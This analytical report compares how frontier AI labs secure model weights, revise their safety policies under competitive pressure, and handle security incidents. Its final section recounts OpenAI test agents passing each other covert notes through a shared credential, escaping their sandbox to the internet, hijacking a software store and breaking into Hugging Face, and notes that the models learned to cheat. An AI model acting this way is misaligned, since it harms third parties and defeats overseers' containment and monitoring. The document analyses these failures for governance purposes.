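OpenAI aligns its controls with general standards such as ISO 27001, which companies in many industries follow, rather than with RAND's scale. Its list of controls for High models includes multi-factor login, least-privilege access, regular patching and multi-person approval for changes to critical infrastructure. Much of this list overlaps with the measures that the Frontier Model Forum regards as foundational. An outsider can't tell from it whether OpenAI could stop a crime syndicate or a foreign intelligence service. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance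 Framework*, which it wrote to meet Californian and European rules, adds encrypted weights, screening of staff and contractors, and default limits on outgoing connections from running models.

Anthropic separates what it promises from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Once models can help expert-backed teams make novel weapons, it recommends security roughly in line with SL4 for every frontier developer, but promises only that its own protections will be at least as strong as ASL-3. For models that could compress two years of AI progress into one, it recommends about SL4 for the industry, along with controls that even a malicious chief executive could not get around. Its own plan for such models consists mainly of research into better defences, complete logs and closer testing. Anthropic considers the stronger security appropriate but won't guarantee it alone. It may still deliver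 more than it promises, and says it broadly expects to lead the industry.

Google DeepMind is unusually open about trading security against the pace of research. It accepts that state agencies might want a model that greatly assists cyberattacks, yet recommends only SL2 with extra measures. It reasons that automated defences and social adaptation could limit the damage from a theft, so higher levels, with their "costs to innovation", are probably not warranted. For a model that can fully automate its AI researchers' work, it recommends SL4 despite the harm to innovation. However, a company without rivals would make a similar trade-off, and Google doesn't say how much of that harm comes from competition.

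By the time of METR's comparison, Meta and xAI had also promised to secure their model weights. Meta's policy covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, but not automated AI research, the capability for which Google recommends its highest security level. Meta promised to stop development if a model reached the critical threshold and the company could not reduce the risk. xAI set numerical thresholds that it said it "may utilize". METR found conditions for halting a release in xAI's policy, but none for halting development.

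### Where containment fits

The labs' security commitments are mainly about theft of model weights, and less about theft of algorithmic insights. However, in 2024, Anthropic described non-binding plans for ASL-3 that included limits on which employees could see its training techniques.

OpenAI covers containment in another part of its framework, which lists sandboxing and limits on internet access among the example safeguards against a misaligned model (one that acts against its developer's intentions). OpenAI requires safeguards against misalignment before it uses a model with High cyber ability on a large scale internally.

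OpenAI and its critics have disagreed about when that requirement applies. According to Fortune (2026), safety experts claimed in February 2026 that OpenAI had failed to apply the safeguards to GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach High cyber risk. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only for models that could also operate independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not been shown to do so. The framework gives some support to both sides, because the requirement itself contains no such condition but the description of the risk next to it links the danger to long-range autonomy.

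People could honestly disagree about the ambiguity, but OpenAI resolved it in the way that required less work. In July, OpenAI models under test broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune noted that the models had reportedly run independently for days, which would seem to meet OpenAI's condition.

### Clauses about rivals

OpenAI added a clause in April 2025 for the case in which another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower its own requirements for that ability, but only if it:

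- rigorously confirms what the other developer has done;
- judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- announces the change publicly;
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to prove it.

Under a less conspicuous passage with fewer conditions, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also considers the risk that other companies' models already pose when it judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI doesn't require an announcement when the group does this.

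In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind warned that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones. The overview of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), published in September, omits that warning and instead stresses that some safeguards help society only if all relevant organisations adopt them. But both that version and the current one let Google treat security below the recommended level as adequate if it matches the security of other models with similar capabilities or risks.

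Anthropic's 2025 policy had a similar exception. If a rival passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection, Anthropic might lower its own required safeguards, since its model would add little to the danger. If it did so, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

These clauses can be read as admissions of competitive pressure, since a lab that expected to keep its safeguards whatever happened would not need an exception. OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium risk". Fortune (2025) described the company's revision as making it possible to release a "critical risk" model once a rival had released a similar one. Experts were divided, and several praised OpenAI for publishing an updated framework at all.

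The same clauses could also slow a race. Suppose safeguards were scored from 0 to 10 and two labs both followed OpenAI's rule. Neither could lower its safeguards first, because each would need proof that the other's had already fallen below its own. If one lab fell to 4, the other would still have to stay above 4. Google's rule is weaker because it only requires a lab to match the others. If every lab followed Google's rule and all were at 2, each could call its security adequate.

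Neither rule helps much against a lab that has made no such promise. That lab could drop to 1 and lower the minimum for everybody else, much as the least cautious player sets the common level in Polborn's race model.

Because labs keep details of their security secret, OpenAI could hardly confirm rigorously how well a rival protects its weights, so it would struggle to use its exception for security. It could more easily use the exception for safeguards that outsiders can test in a released model. Google, by contrast, needs only its own assessment that it matches the others.

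A lab might also include such clauses for reasons unrelated to profit. Even a charity with no interest in winning the race could decide that strong security achieves little while thieves have easier targets. The clauses therefore show that labs expect rivals to affect their safeguards, but not whether the labs fear losing money or making a pointless sacrifice.

### The insider exclusion of May 2025

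The ASL-3 security standard was supposed to protect Anthropic's weights against most attackers. Anthropic had always excluded some threats from the standard, such as state programmes that target the company specifically. On 14 May 2025, it amended a footnote to exclude more threats.

| | Insiders outside the scope of the ASL-3 security standard |
|---|---|
| Before 14 May 2025 | Only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" explicitly |
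| From 14 May 2025 | Both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders |

Anthropic (2026) calls this a "minor revision" on its policy page and gives no reason. The new wording may cover many people, because Anthropic counted insiders as sophisticated if they could request access to systems that process model weights. It also affects outside attackers, since a hacker who takes over an employee's account gets that employee's access. RAND places protection against insiders at SL3.

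Eight days after the change, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it placed under ASL-3. Critics suspected that Anthropic changed the standard because it could not meet the old one in time. The timing fits that suspicion, but it also fits a more innocent explanation, that engineers checked their defences against the old standard before the deadline and found that it committed the company to more than anyone had intended.

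Anthropic did not abandon insider security. Its 2024 plans included a programme against insider threats, temporary rather than permanent access to the weights, approval by several people, fake weights to trap intruders, and simulated insider attacks. The company therefore knew of stronger measures months before the May deadline, but it is unclear from the plans whether the full set was ready by then or would have stopped a sophisticated insider.

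If Anthropic fell short of the old standard, it could have delayed the model until the defences were ready. The cost of waiting would have depended on its rivals, so competition might have influenced the choice even if technical difficulty caused the shortfall. But a company without rivals might also have chosen to amend the footnote instead of delaying the model.

### Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0

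In 2023, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. This meant delaying a model if its safeguards weren't ready. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still opened with that pledge. The policy also promised an ASL-4 standard that would prevent states from stealing model weights, though Anthropic had not yet specified it.

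Version 3.0, effective from 24 February 2026, removed the unconditional pledge. Anthropic said that risk depends on the whole industry, and that if one lab paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and responsible labs would lose the ability to do safety research on frontier models. It said this had not yet happened but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

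Anthropic now promises to delay in two situations:

- It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay development and release as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong case for safety. It will then delay as needed until it matches or exceeds their overall protection.

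If a single rival adopts a much better safeguard, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, provided it can do so at similar or lower cost. But it won't necessarily delay anything.

Anthropic's policy before 2026 also had an exception for rivals, which allowed it to lower its safeguards only if there was a dangerous rival. The main change is that Anthropic is now bound to delay only if it has good evidence about its rivals. Labs know little about each other's internal models and defences, so in most uncertain cases Anthropic will not have to delay.

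This is the clearest written support for the claim about competition. The hardest part of that claim to prove is that a lab would adopt stronger measures if no rival were close behind, and Anthropic has promised to do that. But the promise requires little of Anthropic while several labs are near the frontier, and Anthropic itself judges whether it has a lead. The policy also concerns future decisions, so it doesn't show that Anthropic has rejected a particular security measure because of a rival.

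Economic models give mixed support to Anthropic's reasoning. In Gan's model, a slowdown by one lab achieves much less than a common limit. But in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, it can lead rivals to slow down too if the commitment is convincing, and an unconditional pledge is one way to make it convincing. Neither model includes Anthropic's concern that a paused lab would lose its influence on safety research and public policy.

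Anthropic also gave reasons unrelated to rivals. It found fixed lists of controls for future models "overly rigid", and it could not yet specify which tests would show that a model had passed a threshold. Two weeks before the new policy took effect, it had announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross one of its thresholds for automated AI research, but that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. Crossing the threshold would have brought new obligations. A sceptic could say that, as in May 2025, the rules changed just as they were about to apply. A more sympathetic reader could say that a policy is unworkable if nobody can measure whether a model has crossed its thresholds.

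Version 3.0 made some commitments stricter. Anthropic must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. If it justifies continuing partly by arguing that rivals' models make the risk unavoidable, it must compare its safeguards with theirs, and both the board and the separate trust must approve the report. It must also obtain an outside review when a report on highly capable models leaves out information that a safety researcher would need. In April, version 3.2 let the trust request outside reviews and approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether the resulting safeguards were good enough.

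### OpenAI's rules after the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, a model then in development.

OpenAI described its new rules on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Programs that run code written by a model now need stronger sandboxes. OpenAI also redesigned its networks so that breaking into one program or service should not be enough to reach the internet.

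OpenAI also changed its monitoring. It had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest, which was its internal coding agents and its largest runs of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It had not monitored every run in which a model used tools. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reported that nobody had been monitoring the model that escaped.

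OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, it requires monitoring whenever the model uses tools. Detectors check the model's internal activity at every step and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. If the investigators find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, they alert staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

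OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power used by the activity it covers. The company wrote that the work on its research environments had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", including a two-week pause in some training.

OpenAI accepted these changes after it learned more, even though they slowed it down. The earlier gap in monitoring is harder to explain. OpenAI was already using a monitoring system on other work, so it could probably have covered more runs sooner. It may have saved the computing power because of competition, or it may have ranked the risks in good faith but in the wrong order. The resources needed for the repair suggest that the gap wasn't entirely a simple configuration error.

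The incident also exposed a gap in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had promised to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified suitable safeguards and security controls, and it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. When it reported that Astra might be Critical, it had not published the update. It let some Astra training and evaluations continue under the new controls and kept many other workloads paused. The new controls could be seen as the missing standard, or as a standard OpenAI wrote only once it needed one. In the same statement, OpenAI promised to revise the framework to cover training as well as release.

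An earlier OpenAI revision was also mixed. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said version 2 introduced "stronger requirements". A critical blog post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, agreed that the new version was clearer and welcomed its attention to misaligned models inside the company. But it objected that OpenAI rarely specified how certain it had to be that a safeguard worked, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

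### What the changes followed

The table lists the main changes in order. "Looser" and "stricter" describe the text, not the lab's actual defences.

| Date | Change | Direction | What came before it, or the lab's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic tests its models for dangerous abilities every six months instead of every three | Looser | It had finished one round three days late, and said that the short interval led to rushed tests |
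| April 2025 | OpenAI adds its clause on rivals and new safeguards against misaligned models | Both | More frequent releases and more capable models |
| May 2025 | Anthropic excludes more insiders from ASL-3 | Looser | The first ASL-3 model was eight days away |
| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its unconditional pledge and adds risk reports | Both | Concern about rivals; thresholds that were becoming hard to measure |
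| April 2026 | Google DeepMind raises its security level for misuse risks from SL2 to SL2 with extra measures | Stricter | No public trigger |
| April 2026 | Anthropic's trust gains power over outside reviews | Stricter | No public trigger |
| August 2026 | OpenAI requires stronger isolation and wider monitoring | Stricter | The Hugging Face incident and the findings about Astra |

Anthropic loosened its promises three times, each time when an obligation was close or it had just missed one. That pattern fits a lab that finds its promises harder to keep than it expected. Anthropic cited competition as a reason only for the February 2026 change. The October 2024 change probably reflected the difficulty of testing, since a three-day delay is too short to suggest much commercial pressure.

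Missed deadlines and competition partly overlap as explanations. A lab that ties its security requirements to model capability doesn't know when it will have to comply, because the date depends on how quickly its models improve. Competition can bring that date forward by speeding up research, and it also gives the lab more to lose by waiting. Researchers could separate the two explanations using internal records of whether managers considered a delay and why they rejected it, but the labs have not published any.

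Google raised its security standard, which is evidence against a simple race to the bottom. The extra measures include background checks, dedicated insider-risk teams, simulated attacks by skilled adversaries, and round-the-clock incident response. A staff member at GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, called the higher standard "especially valuable" in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, but found Google's accountability to outsiders limited.

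These measures mostly take money rather than researchers' time, so a lab in a race could adopt them more easily than the strict isolation of SL4. Google may already have had many of them in place, since it says its actual security often exceeds the levels it recommends. If so, tightening the text would have taken little extra money or work.

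## Security compared across labs with different budgets

If money is the main obstacle to strong security, the richest labs should be the best protected. Race models also predict that a lab with fewer resources will be the first to skip measures that slow its research. Outsiders can't test either idea because they have no measure of how secure each lab is. Independent raters rely on what companies publish and on questionnaires that companies can decline to answer.

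### How companies scored on protecting weights

Fifteen AI companies made voluntary promises to the White House in 2023, and Apple joined them in July 2024. One promise was to protect proprietary and unreleased model weights. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) searched the companies' own public documents for evidence that they had kept their promises by the end of 2024.

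The researchers divided eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions. Three were about weights: whether the company keeps them in a suitably secure environment, has a programme to detect insider threats, and limits access to people who need the weights for their jobs. Two researchers each answered every question separately. They agreed on 76 per cent of the 480 answers and settled the rest with their co-authors.

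Weight security was the promise with the weakest evidence. The paper's abstract gives an average score of 17 per cent, with 11 of the 16 companies at zero, but its tables give an average of 23 per cent, with ten companies at zero. The difference comes from Palantir, a data-analysis company. The tables give it full marks automatically because, as far as the researchers knew, it did not develop frontier models. Among the other 15 companies, ten scored zero and the average was 18 per cent.

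A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so a company that scored zero may still have security measures in place. The companies had not promised to publish proof of their defences, and Wang and colleagues accept that too much detail could help attackers. They argue that most companies could still disclose more, because at least one company provided evidence on each of the three questions.

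The researchers also counted only statements about a company's own weights, so general cloud security earned nothing. This rule decided several scores:

- IBM and Nvidia sell security services to customers, but neither clearly said that it used them to protect its own models. Both scored zero.
- Inflection, a start-up, restricted access to its data and code but did not mention weights. It also scored zero.
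- Meta said that it intended to detect insider threats, but gave no evidence that it had started.
- Anthropic described tools for managing access, but lost a point because it did not say that they restricted access to weights.

Each company was scored on three questions, so one judgement can change a score substantially. Meta received no credit on two of the questions because it had stated only intentions. If the researchers had accepted those intentions, Meta's score would have risen from 0 to 67 per cent, level with the best-scoring developers.

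### Scores and revenue

The table groups the 15 companies by their approximate annual revenue around 2024.

| Revenue | Points out of three for weight security | Group average |
|---|---|---|
| Over $100 billion | Microsoft 2, Amazon 1, Google 1, Apple 0, Meta 0, Nvidia 0 | 22% |
| $20 billion to $100 billion | Adobe 0, IBM 0, Salesforce 0 | 0% |
| Under $5 billion | Anthropic 2, OpenAI 2, Cohere 0, Inflection 0, Scale AI 0, Stability AI 0 | 22% |

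The richest and poorest groups have the same average, and scores vary just as widely within each. Anthropic and OpenAI both scored higher than Google and Amazon, which had many times their revenue. Microsoft earned two points and Apple none, although either could have paid for far more security than the questions covered. However, Apple had signed only five months before the cutoff, while the others had at least 15 months to publish.

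The scores track membership of the Frontier Model Forum more closely than they track revenue. All eight points went to Forum members, and Meta was the only member without any. Members may protect their weights better because they train some of the most capable models and have more to lose. But the Forum publishes reports partly meant to help companies meet voluntary commitments, so its members may just be better at documenting what they do.

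The rule against counting general security probably puts large companies at a disadvantage in the scoring. A lab inside Google or Microsoft can use security staff, monitoring systems and secure networks that the parent company already has for other purposes. These defences could protect the weights without earning a point, so rich companies may have an advantage that the scores don't reflect. But a large company also has more employees and systems for an attacker to exploit.

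### The 2026 ratings

The latest edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on safety in general. The institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence until 3 June from public documents, news reports and a questionnaire. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, though not every expert graded every area. Each expert decided how to weigh the evidence.

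The index has no separate grade for security. The Future of Life Institute says it cannot assess what companies spend on protecting weights because they rarely disclose it. The questionnaire was not designed to collect this information. Of its 35 questions, 16 concerned whistleblowing and only three concerned models that companies use internally.

The closest available grade is for safety frameworks, the labs' frontier safety policies. The table compares each lab's grade with its resources and its published promise on securing its model weights. Overall scores are on a scale from 0 to 4.3.

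| Lab | Resources | Published promise on weight security | Answered questionnaire | Framework grade | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Private company valued at $380 billion in February 2026 | ASL-3 protections or better | Yes | B− | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | Private company valued at $852 billion in March 2026 | Layered defences and outside audits | Yes | C+ | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | Parent company with revenue over $100 billion | Recommends SL2 with extra measures, rising to SL4 | Yes | C | 2.01 |
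| Meta | Revenue over $100 billion | Will secure its weights | Yes | C− | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | Smaller Chinese company | No published framework | Yes | D− | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | Parent company with revenue over $100 billion | No published framework | No | D− | 0.87 |
| xAI | Well-funded American company | Will secure its weights | No | D | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | Smaller Chinese company | No published framework | No | F | 0.47 |
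| Mistral | French start-up | No published framework | No | F | 0.33 |

The five companies that answered the questionnaire have the five highest overall scores. Answering affects the grades directly, because it is one of the index's 37 indicators, and indirectly, because it gives the experts more to credit. Axios reported in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that xAI had fallen from fourth place to seventh. This was also the first time since the original edition that xAI had not returned the questionnaire, so less disclosure could explain part of the fall.

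A good grade also does not reliably indicate that a lab has made strong security promises. The experts praised Google DeepMind for using RAND's security levels, which make its recommendations easier to check, but it received a lower framework grade than OpenAI, which does not specify a level. The overall score covers topics even less related to security, such as child safety, military work and whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe.

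SaferAI, another non-profit, publishes its own ratings of safety frameworks. The index uses SaferAI's indicators and draws on its evidence, but different people do the grading. Agreement between the two ratings about a lab would therefore be weaker confirmation than agreement between two separate investigations.

### Separating budget from willingness

Some companies in these ratings have similar scores despite very different budgets. The overall scores of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, for example, differ by only 0.01, though Z.ai is much smaller. Alibaba Cloud belongs to one of China's largest technology companies and has a corporate security team working alongside the team that builds its models.

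Meta rose from sixth place to fourth in the Future of Life Institute's ranking between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions, and it was extremely wealthy throughout. The institute credits Meta with a more detailed framework and notes that the company's attitude to the risks of advanced AI changed after a leadership reshuffle. This suggests that willingness mattered more than budget, at least for what Meta was prepared to put in writing.

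Mistral has both a small budget and a low score, but the budget may not explain the score. According to the institute, Mistral's leaders consistently play down the risks of frontier AI, so they might publish little about safeguards even if they had more money. At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, Mistral and Z.ai, then called Zhipu, both signed commitments that included developing a safety framework. Neither had published one by the 2026 index. Lack of money is an unlikely reason, because writing a framework costs very little compared with training a model.

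A company with more than $100 billion in revenue can afford an insider-threat programme, so if it doesn't have one, it must have a reason other than price. It might be worried about competition, because such a programme can slow researchers down, or it might consider the threat small. If the company has a programme but hasn't disclosed it, there is no weak safeguard to explain.

The 2026 scores fit one prediction of the race models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind lead in capability and have the highest scores, while companies further behind generally score lower. Trailing labs might be cutting safeguards to catch up, but the leaders also have more dangerous models, which call for stronger safeguards, and they attract more attention from governments and journalists. The Future of Life Institute found that the five labs with frameworks had published or updated fuller versions as legal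 deadlines approached in the United States and Europe.

### Developers that publish their weights

Some developers, including Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, have released open-weight models, whose weights anybody can download. A thief gains nothing by stealing a file that is already public, so these companies have less reason to protect their weights.

This affects the White House scores. Six of the ten developers that scored zero (Cohere, IBM, Meta, Nvidia, Salesforce and Stability AI) had published the weights of the model that Wang and colleagues treated as each company's flagship. The promise covered only proprietary and unreleased weights, so it hardly applied to those models. The researchers made an allowance for Palantir because it did not develop frontier models, but not for open-weight developers.

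Removing those six companies and Microsoft, which also published the weights of its flagship model, Phi-4, raises the average from 18 to 25 per cent. Among the eight remaining companies, the three richest average 22 per cent and the four smallest 33 per cent. Open weights therefore explain many of the zeros, but rich companies show no advantage in these scores even when open-weight companies are excluded.

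Under the Gordon–Loeb formula, a plan to publish a model's weights could greatly reduce how much a lab should spend on protecting them. In the earlier example, a lab that would lose $10 billion from a theft should spend about $131 million on preventing it. If the lab planned to publish the weights soon, a thief would gain only a few months of early access. Assuming that this would cost the lab $100 million, it should spend about $4 million. A developer in that position could have weak security for its weights even without pressure from rivals.

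Competition could still affect security indirectly if a lab publishes its weights to win users from a leading rival. The lab then never again has to pay to guard those weights, but it can no longer monitor or withdraw the model.

Publishing a model's weights doesn't remove the need for other kinds of security. An attacker who alters a model before its release could compromise everyone who downloads it. Training methods may stay secret after the weights are public, and the developer may have stronger unreleased models. Containment matters as much as it does at any other lab.

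The Chinese open-weight developers are also difficult to compare with American labs because, as the Future of Life Institute points out, American companies commonly publish voluntary commitments, whereas Chinese companies tend to follow laws, government standards and even draft rules. China requires some AI services to pass a security assessment before release, and it can fine companies that break its rules up to 50 million yuan or 5 per cent of turnover.

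No binding national rule in China explicitly addresses the risks of frontier AI, so these requirements don't replace a frontier safety policy. But a company could have told a regulator about defences that it hasn't described publicly. A low grade for DeepSeek or Alibaba is therefore better evidence that the company lacks a published policy than that its computers are easy to break into.

### What would allow a better comparison

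Excluding Palantir, the two ratings together cover 20 AI developers, and only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta appear in both. Only the White House study scores the security of model weights separately. It covers 15 developers at a single date, many of them well behind the frontier.

With so few companies, a moderate security benefit from wealth could easily go unnoticed, because only a strong pattern would stand out from chance. A correlation measures how closely two quantities move together. It is 0 if there is no linear relationship and 1 if they rise together in a perfect straight line. In a standard test, a correlation has to exceed about 0.51 to be statistically significant with 15 companies, and about 0.67 with the nine in the 2026 index.

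Comparing more companies would reduce the effect of chance, but rich and poor labs would still differ in other ways, such as the value of their weights, the skill of their attackers and the quality of their managers. Strong security can also win contracts, so a lab's security could add to its wealth as well as result from it.

A better study would use the same security test at every lab and repeat it over several years. For example, professional testers could try to reach a decoy file stored the same way as the real weights, and record how far they got and how long it took. Researchers would also need each lab's security spending, the dates it adopted important measures, and some estimate of how close its nearest rival was.

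They could then look for times when only one of these factors changed. If a lab raised a large sum while its position in the race stayed the same, and its test results improved after it spent the money on security, a lack of money had probably been limiting its security. If a rival caught up while the lab's funding stayed the same, and managers then loosened access rules or postponed planned measures, competition would be the more likely cause. A large company's purchase of a start-up would help show how much security a lab gains from its parent.

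New laws may produce some of this information. The Future of Life Institute highlights an Illinois law, SB 315, that requires independent audits. The audits would help answer this question only if they covered security, used comparable tests at different labs, and led to at least summary results being published. Elsewhere, researchers would mostly depend on labs' cooperation, because most risk-management measures were still voluntary as of early 2026, according to Bengio and colleagues.

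## Thefts, intrusions and escaped test agents

A security incident can reveal a failed defence that a lab's policy would not, because the policy describes only the defences the lab intends to have. Accounts published afterwards sometimes also show who knew about the weakness beforehand.

The same questions apply to each incident below: which safeguard was missing or switched off, what it would have cost, who decided to do without it, and whether any document links that decision to haste or to competition with a rival.

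### Intruders and insiders

Nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of frontier model weights by December 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, and none of the 2026 cases described here changes that. The people in these cases took or accessed documents, code and conversations.

In early 2023, a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI's staff discussed their latest technology. The hacker took details about the design of OpenAI's systems but did not reach the computers where the company builds and stores its models, according to Silicon UK's *Hacker Stole OpenAI Internal Documents*, which relayed New York Times reporting. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, a syndicated Reuters story, adds that the details concerned GPT-4. OpenAI told Reuters that the hacker had seen only Slack channels open to the whole company.

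OpenAI's reply also implies that every employee could read channels containing sensitive design details. The missing safeguard was restricting those channels to the teams that need them, as RAND's second insight security level requires. This costs almost no money, but it slows the exchange of ideas, which even a lab without rivals might dislike. It is unclear who chose to keep the channels so open, or why.

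OpenAI executives told the staff and the board about the intrusion in April 2023. They did not tell the public because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They did not tell the FBI because they believed the hacker was a private individual without ties to a foreign government. Outsiders learned of it about 15 months later. OpenAI then told Jackson (*OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked*, 2024) that it had "identified and fixed the underlying issue".

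In Google's best-known case, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted a former employee in January 2026. Prosecutors had accused him of stealing thousands of pages of confidential information about the company's AI technology on behalf of China. The verdict doesn't establish which control should have stopped the theft. Google could certainly have paid for insider monitoring, but documents that engineers need for their work are hard to protect however much a company spends. If rivalry contributed to the theft, it may have done so by creating demand for the documents.

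In July 2026, three researchers from the security company Hacktron AI broke into OpenAI under its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders who find flaws. They started at OpenAI's public community forum, which runs on another company's software. Digital Trends' *Security researchers used Claude to hack into OpenAI* reports that some login tokens stored there also worked on employees' ChatGPT accounts, which led the researchers to a large internal code repository. They did not reach any model weights.

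The break-in took less than 72 hours and under $3,000 of AI use, according to Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026). That is well within the resources of the attackers that RAND's SL2 is meant to stop. However, RAND set those budgets in 2024, when $3,000 bought an attacker much less help. The researchers' first attempt had failed, and they succeeded the day after Anthropic released a stronger model. OpenAI's defences had therefore weakened relative to its attackers, although OpenAI had not changed them.

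Keeping forum logins separate from employee accounts would have taken little money or time. Dividing the code repository would have been more disruptive. Reuters reported that anyone with access to OpenAI's code could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work, although OpenAI said it kept much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls.

On 30 September, OpenAI's security team found a recording device behind a television in an executive conference room. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI engineer arrested over hidden recording device had booked one-way ticket* reports that the device had been there for about two days, and that federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer on 9 October. According to the criminal complaint, he was not authorised to enter the room. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source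 code or customer data.

Prosecutors charged the engineer under a law against secret recording. His lawyer pointed out to The National that they had not charged him with stealing trade secrets or working for a foreign government, and called the allegations out of character (*OpenAI employee and Saudi suspect ‘came to the US with a dream’*, 2026). If the complaint is accurate, OpenAI failed to keep an unauthorised employee out of a sensitive room, but limited the damage by searching the room. Room searches are cheap and hardly slow research, so even a lab in a close race has little reason to avoid them.

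Later in October, Cathedral, a start-up that sells AI-based cybersecurity, got into Anthropic's sales, human resources and IT systems. Its human researchers had tried for a few days without success. According to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, Cathedral's AI agents then found a way in through other companies' business software in less than 12 hours. The agents reached meeting transcripts, salary information and Slack messages. Anthropic said that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity, that it cut off access the same day, and that Cathedral did not reach source code or weights.

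Both companies had an interest in how people saw the incident. Cathedral benefits when customers are frightened, and Anthropic accused it of exaggerating the implications for national security. Alex Stamos, head of security at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings for The Washington Post and considered them significant. He thought Anthropic could have done much better.

The Infobae columnist argued that companies racing to train the next model will always put security second, because securing sales software takes time away from training. The case gives little support to this opinion about incentives, since thousands of companies outside AI use the same software and may have the same weaknesses without being in such a race.

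The column points to a more useful distinction between the part of a lab that builds models behind strong defences and the part that runs ordinary office software. Separating the two protects weights fairly well, but it protects algorithmic insights less, because researchers discuss them in meetings and on Slack.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. The test, ExploitGym, involved GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. In its technical report, OpenAI describes the prototype as the main driver of the attack that followed.

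OpenAI had switched off the filters that stop its commercial models from doing dangerous cyber work, because they would have hidden the models' full ability. The reason was sound, but without the filters the remaining barriers mattered more. The agents were supposed to have no contact with the internet or one another, but they could install software from an internal store, and OpenAI had given many of its research workloads the same credential for that store. Agents used this shared access to exchange messages, and later exploited flaws in the store's software to reach the internet.

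| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| 8 to 26 May | Left notes for one another during training runs and eventually reached the internet | An internal team noticed some of the messages and forbidden internet access around 26 May |
| 26 to 27 June | Took administrator control of the software store during a cyber test | Responders investigated an alert and traced it to the test; on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
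| 4 to 7 July | Overloaded the store until it stopped working | Found the takeover, shut down the store, removed the shared credential from new work, blocked known weaknesses, then resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
| 8 to 13 July | Reached the internet again, built a new message board and broke into Hugging Face | Did not yet know about the break-in |
| 19 to 20 July | Gained control of parts of OpenAI's own research systems | Investigated a new alert, connected the agents to Hugging Face and stopped the tests |

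Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. It announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had broken in, but did not know whose it was. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that OpenAI publicly accepted responsibility five days later. By then the agents had downloaded four private code repositories and taken credentials for Hugging Face's systems.

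Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. If OpenAI had stopped the run in June, it would have lost the results of one evaluation. In July, a longer pause would have given engineers time to look for other weaknesses in the store, but the tests resumed two days after the shutdown. Agents then got through a different flaw in the same software.

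That flaw was previously unknown, so OpenAI could not have fixed it with an ordinary update. A lab can still prepare for unknown flaws by making sure no single failure defeats every barrier. In 2024, RAND's SL3 called for two independent security layers around model weights, so the principle was familiar, although RAND was not writing about containment.

The delay since May made the problem worse. OpenAI had trained the prototype during the weeks when agents could reach the message board and the internet. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security*, OpenAI found that it had inadvertently trained the models to cheat and to communicate with one another. An earlier fix might therefore have changed the model's behaviour as well as closed its escape route.

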